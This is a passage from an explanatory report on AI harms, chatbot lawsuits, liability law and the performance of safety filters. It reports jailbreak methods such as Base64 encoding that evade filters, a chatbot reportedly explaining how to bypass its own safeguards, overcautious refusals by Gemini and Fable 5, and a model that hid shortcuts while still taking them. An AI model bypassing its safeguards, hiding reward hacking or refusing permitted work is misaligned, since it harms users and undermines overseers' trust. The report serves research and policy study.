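|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
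| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | One of a group of cases in San Francisco |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of a man who had killed his mother | A federal judge refused in April to pause the case |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | OpenAI failed to warn police about a future mass shooter | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |

Lawyers in these cases argue about whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, a plaintiff can usually sue over a defect without proving that the company was careless. If it is a service or a form of speech, the plaintiff may have to prove negligence, meaning that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm.

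The Florida federal judge Anne Conway gave the best-known answer in Garcia in May 2025. She held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling was preliminary, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind other courts. The settlement then ended the case before a jury could hear it. The settlement terms are secret, and although the family may have received compensation, the public got no account of what the company knew.

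On February 3, 2026, a California judge ordered Raine and other cases to be coordinated (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and says he broke its terms of use. The San Francisco litigation was ongoing on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

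Lyons, the federal case, is partly about the same events as one of the San Francisco cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, while the federal one concerns his suicide. The judge let both continue because he doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

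Plaintiffs can win without a ruling that the software is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, though the court wouldn't treat the platforms as products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. The case is a precedent for suing over design, but it involved social media feeds rather than chatbots.

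Proving that a chatbot caused harm may be harder than proving that it counts as a product. Suppose that 10 people in a group of vulnerable users would have gone to hospital anyway, and with a faulty chatbot 15 do. The chatbot caused five of the cases, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only a third. Claimants in a civil court usually have to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their harm, so on the statistics alone all 15 would lose. If 25 went to hospital, the chance would be 60% and all 25 could win, including the 10 who would have gone anyway. Most claimants therefore need evidence about their own case, and the best evidence is often the record of what the chatbot told them.

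### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after she described scenarios of gun violence. Its staff discussed alerting the police, but the company decided against it. She later opened a second account.

By November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with Harvard research fellow Caio Machado. Students and teachers filed 30 of them, after victims' families had filed seven (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's government also sued in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

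In a motion that became public on December 7, OpenAI argued that it doesn't have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. According to the company's account of the chats, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), ChatGPT refused the user's requests over 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. Those totals prove little, since one harmful answer could matter more than many refusals. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had also told her how to get around its safeguards.

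Matthias's argument doesn't help OpenAI much here, because the main complaint is that people at the company saw a warning and chose not to pass it on, which is an ordinary human decision. The plaintiffs allege that some staff recommended telling the police and their leaders overruled them. It is unresolved whether the law required the company to act, and a legislature could decide that either way.

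Both sides have decent arguments. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, whereas ChatGPT's users include novelists and people describing their fears. Machado warns that a broad duty to report could push companies to refer ambiguous cases to the police. But OpenAI's staff had already picked out this account for review, so a duty limited to cases a person has examined would cover far fewer conversations.

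In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence concerns whether the company could foresee a user's plans rather than its model's behaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. The company has since changed its criteria for reporting users and says it would now report the same activity. It has also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. On Bovens's definition, none of this is accountability, because nobody can compel OpenAI to keep the promises or penalise it for a bad decision under the new criteria.

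The courts have been more effective at getting information. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the chats secret, though she allowed narrow redactions. OpenAI argues in California that the lawsuits belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In British Columbia, it is contesting an order from the privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The two positions are compatible, but both delay when the company has to answer.

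### Liability law in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases where victims must prove fault. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

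The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so Europeans won't need a ruling like Judge Conway's. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The directive also addresses the problem of opacity by letting a court presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them.

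One of the defences preserves Matthias's gap. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. National governments may restrict this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, the victim bears the loss from a defect nobody could have discovered, because legislators chose that rule and not because of how AI works.

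The directive also leaves out most of the harms raised in debates over bias and privacy. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files, but discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses don't create liability by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would still have to use discrimination law. Moffatt, who lost only money, couldn't have used the directive either.

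### Proposals in the United States

American law is more fragmented. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that the tribunal heard in Air Canada's case, but it does not make companies automatically liable, because they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

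Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about the models. The RISE Act might produce more transparency, but doctors could be blamed for failures they had little control over, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

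Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing AI engineers, who could then lose their livelihoods for careless work. This would give an engineer under pressure to release an unsafe system a strong reason to refuse. But a licensing board would face the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people may work on one model, so the board might punish a junior engineer for an executive's decision.

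State governments are also suing under existing law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general filed cases against OpenAI on October 14. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

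### Principle, proof or enforcement

In principle, there is a small gap in accountability over who is to blame for harms that nobody could have foreseen, though legislators can still decide who pays for them. None of the main cases here falls into that gap. Uber's managers knew their car needed supervision, Air Canada could have checked its own policy, and Australian officials had legal advice.

Robodebt was a failure of enforcement, because the tribunal reached the right answer years before anyone with power acted on it. Air Canada's case suggests a milder enforcement problem, in which the law works for the rare customer who keeps a screenshot and sues. The main difficulty in the suicide cases is proof, because a family has to show what the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. In Tumbler Ridge, the law itself is unsettled, and better evidence can't resolve whether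 a duty to warn should exist.

Proof and enforcement are also connected because the company usually holds the evidence. OpenAI at first refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chats. Even with a government's money and lawyers, the province got them only by suing.

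## Whether guardrails reduce these harms, and what they cost

Proving that AI causes a harm and that the law leaves it uncorrected doesn't show that any particular guardrail would help. The case for a guardrail also depends on the last two of the five claims, that it would reduce the harm and that this benefit would outweigh the guardrail's drawbacks. Researchers have tested both claims far more often for software filters than for laws, mainly because anyone can run thousands of requests through a filter in an afternoon.

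### What filters catch and what they block

A filter is usually a smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own filters, which are mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. That version also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

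That average covers large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in an easier chemistry test but 26.05% in a graduate-level one. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes.

The newer version has two stages. A detector that uses little computing power monitors the internal activity Claude already produces and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to computing costs. Testers made 198,000 attempts to beat it and found one serious vulnerability.

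General-purpose filters do worse. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 1,993 requests in English and Chinese. One of the best-balanced missed 9.58% of the harmful requests and flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. Simple codes such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, defeated even the leading filters. Other AI models supplied most of the labels for what counted as harmful, so some of the filters' apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

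A filter's results also depend heavily on the test. In Wu and colleagues' study, Google's ShieldGemma filters wrongly blocked a lot of harmless material. But *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones, while Meta's Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones. A hospital choosing a filter would need to test it on its own patients' questions.

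Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that any gain in security must reduce usefulness or speed. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they tested. Microsoft's Azure filter got perfect scores on three of their sets of harmless requests but 0.010 out of 1 on one set of attacks, which suggests it let nearly all of those attacks through. The most careful language models detected attacks well, but some took more than eight seconds per request.

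Yet *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two findings are compatible because changing one filter's threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but a better filter can reduce both, as Anthropic's second version did.

### Blocking almost all of biology

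Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. The company says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it did this deliberately. It thought the new model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

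*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, in tests by outsiders, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the ones that the filter blocked. When the testers counted blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%.

In August Anthropic updated the filter, cutting these interventions by about 85%. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use the model for much of their work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a founder whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

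The downside of these filters is therefore fairly clear and affects mostly one group of users, but the benefit is much harder to measure. In tests, the filters stop most attempts to get dangerous answers, but nobody knows how many of the people they have stopped could have built a weapon.

A filter also protects only the conversations it screens. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in screening, which a more accurate filter would not have closed.

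### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose people send a chatbot a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the requests it flags are harmful. Most of its flags are wrong despite its low error rates because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

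| Filter | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 16.5% |
| Two filters like the first, if both must agree | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |

The last row assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a novelist's question about poison might fool both.

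*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against impersonation. Suppose a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its alarms are correct, but if one in 1,000 is, only 8.3% are. The paper suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large bank transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

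How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. A student whose chemistry question gets blocked can rephrase it. If the chatbot company sent every alarm to the police, officers would investigate 9,999 innocent requests to find 99 harmful ones. Staff could check the alarms first, but at five minutes each that would take about 840 hours. This is a strong reason to limit any duty to warn, like the one at issue in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, to cases a person has already examined.

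### Why no filter can be perfect

Suppose a company lets its model write any program except one that would delete a user's files. No filter can enforce this rule perfectly, because it would have to determine whether any given program will ever delete the files. When a program runs a long calculation and deletes the files only if it finishes, the filter has to determine whether the calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

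In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long proved a general limit on filters. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the policy, as one can for a list of banned phrases. When no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

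Filters can still work well despite this result, because infinitely many texts can be a tiny share of what people ask for. Amer and colleagues say their result sets no minimum on a filter's average error. The proof also doesn't apply to a model with a fixed maximum output length, because a perfect filter then exists in principle, though perhaps nobody knows how to build it. The error rates Wu and colleagues measured come from the filters' design and training, so better engineering could reduce them.

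The proof matters for drafting laws because a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice may be impossible to meet. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerable error rate and the kind of use and kind of attacker it applies to.

Monitoring what a program does is easier than predicting what it will do. Monitoring software can block a command that deletes files without analysing the program beforehand, but only if it can check and stop every command and the forbidden action is easy to define.

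In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can make the agent get a person's approval for purchases above €5,000. It can't reliably enforce a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly, because people have to judge what is fair. So filters and monitors are better suited to preventing dangerous actions and leaks than to preventing discrimination.

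### Safeguards that backfire

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. It had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that users then criticised Gemini for drawing racially diverse people where this was historically inaccurate. Google paused the feature about three weeks after the launch (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*).

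Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, attributed Gemini's image errors to tuning that hadn't allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and to the model becoming so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes him calling the results "embarrassing and wrong".

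Google was trying to fix a real fault, but its correction also applied to requests that didn't need it. The tuning would have looked successful if Google had tested it only on requests for football players. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning failed in a similar way, because the model mentioned shortcuts less but still took them.

A safeguard can also make a system more opaque. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with developing advanced AI. After a backlash, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. When a safeguard is hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the safeguard or the model's limited ability caused it.

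### Asking people to check

Many proposed rules rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

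Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer to a very accurate system could therefore introduce mistakes.

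Reviewers sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse used a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. It probably helped that they had other information about each family, since a reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against.

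In the hypothetical benefits agency, checkers caught 60% of wrongly stopped payments, which spared 300 families after appeals. If they trusted the software too much and caught only 20%, they would spare 100 families at the same salary cost.

In a 2022 paper, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate, since an agency can defend a bad tool by saying that a person has the final word. The person then takes the blame for the tool's mistakes.

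The Loomis decision fits this argument fairly well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score calculated by a secret method, partly because judges could disregard the score, but the court had no evidence that they would know when to do so.

Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can oversee it effectively, before they adopt it. This could delay tools that are better than what they replace. But agencies can collect some of the evidence easily by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

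### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that a tool is being used. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, so if a tool selects 50% of women and 60% of men, the ratio for women is 0.83. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

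In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The law also covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, since a rejected applicant could use a published audit in court.

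New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls didn't get through to the right place.

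Local Law 144 has produced few audits, and nobody has shown that it reduced discrimination. But the law's record is weak evidence against auditing in general, since Microsoft's face analysis software improved sharply after the *Gender Shades* audit, in which the researchers chose which products to test and published the results themselves.

### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to measure its effects, though it isn't specifically about AI. It seems to have reduced data collection. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that an online travel company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers after the law gave people a clearer chance to refuse tracking. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms.

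Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies, many of which collect visitors' data, by 15% soon after the law took effect. Google and Facebook gained market share because websites tended to drop smaller companies. Both changes had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

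The economic losses were large in some markets. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led to the removal of about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the GDPR took effect, the number of venture capital deals in the European Union fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%.

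These figures probably overstate the overall loss from the law, though it would be hard to argue that the loss was small. Some of the missing apps may have depended on the data collection that the law was meant to stop, and Janssen's team put no value on privacy when it estimated what consumers had lost. The venture capital figures cover only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

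The studies also don't show how much harm the GDPR prevented. Storing less data should mean less can leak, but none of them counted leaks, frauds or people who were traced. Differential privacy more directly limits what a model can reveal about a person, but it makes the model less accurate.

### Laws written for AI

Laws specifically about AI are mostly too new to judge.

| Law | What it requires | Timetable |
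|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data checks, record-keeping and human oversight for uses such as hiring and credit | Due in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay them until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems | Postponed to June 2026, then replaced in May by a narrower law due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
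| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at developers of the most advanced models | In force since January 1, 2026 |

Other parts of the AI Act already apply, including its bans (since February 2025) and its duties for general-purpose models (since August 2025). The delay to the high-risk duties gives companies more time, but until those duties start, applicants rejected by a biased system must rely on older laws.

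Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one before anyone found out whether the original worked. The original act required developers and deployers to assess their systems for discrimination. The replacement relies more on telling people when a system has contributed to an important decision and giving them ways to challenge it. Companies can comply with this more easily, but it depends on the people affected to find problems.

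SB 53 will produce some evidence soon, because California's emergency services office must publish summaries of the incidents that developers report, starting in 2027. The law may change less than its supporters hope, because several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Its main addition is a possible penalty of up to $1 million for a company that breaks its own published promises.

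The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation that would override many state AI laws. Because of this uncertainty, a company may spend money preparing for a state law that never takes effect.

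### Innovation and trust

Opponents of these laws say that guardrails slow innovation. The GDPR studies are the best evidence for this, but they are more relevant to some AI laws than to others. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $50,000 risk assessment would be 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500,000 and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. The GDPR applies to both companies, but SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, so it should discourage far fewer start-ups. Colorado's law covers ordinary businesses that use AI, so the GDPR is a better guide to its costs than to those of SB 53.

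Supporters reply that guardrails help innovation by making people trust AI enough to use it. The Australian government made this argument for its guardrails before it dropped them. Bengio and colleagues say that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that guardrails raise trust or that greater trust increases use.

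People also use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. About 70% thought regulation was necessary. Trust may matter more when an AI system diagnoses a disease than when a chatbot writes an email, so the survey doesn't rule out the argument.

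Fable 5 is better evidence that a guardrail can speed up innovation. Anthropic says its broad biology filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier, which benefited programmers while biologists waited. This benefit came from the earlier release rather than from greater trust. The filters also made some customers want to use Claude less, and nobody has published figures comparing the two effects.

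Colorado's new law could provide a fairer test of both arguments. If it takes effect in January 2027 as planned, economists could compare how many employers there use hiring software, and how many applicants agree to be assessed by it, with the numbers in neighbouring states without such a law.
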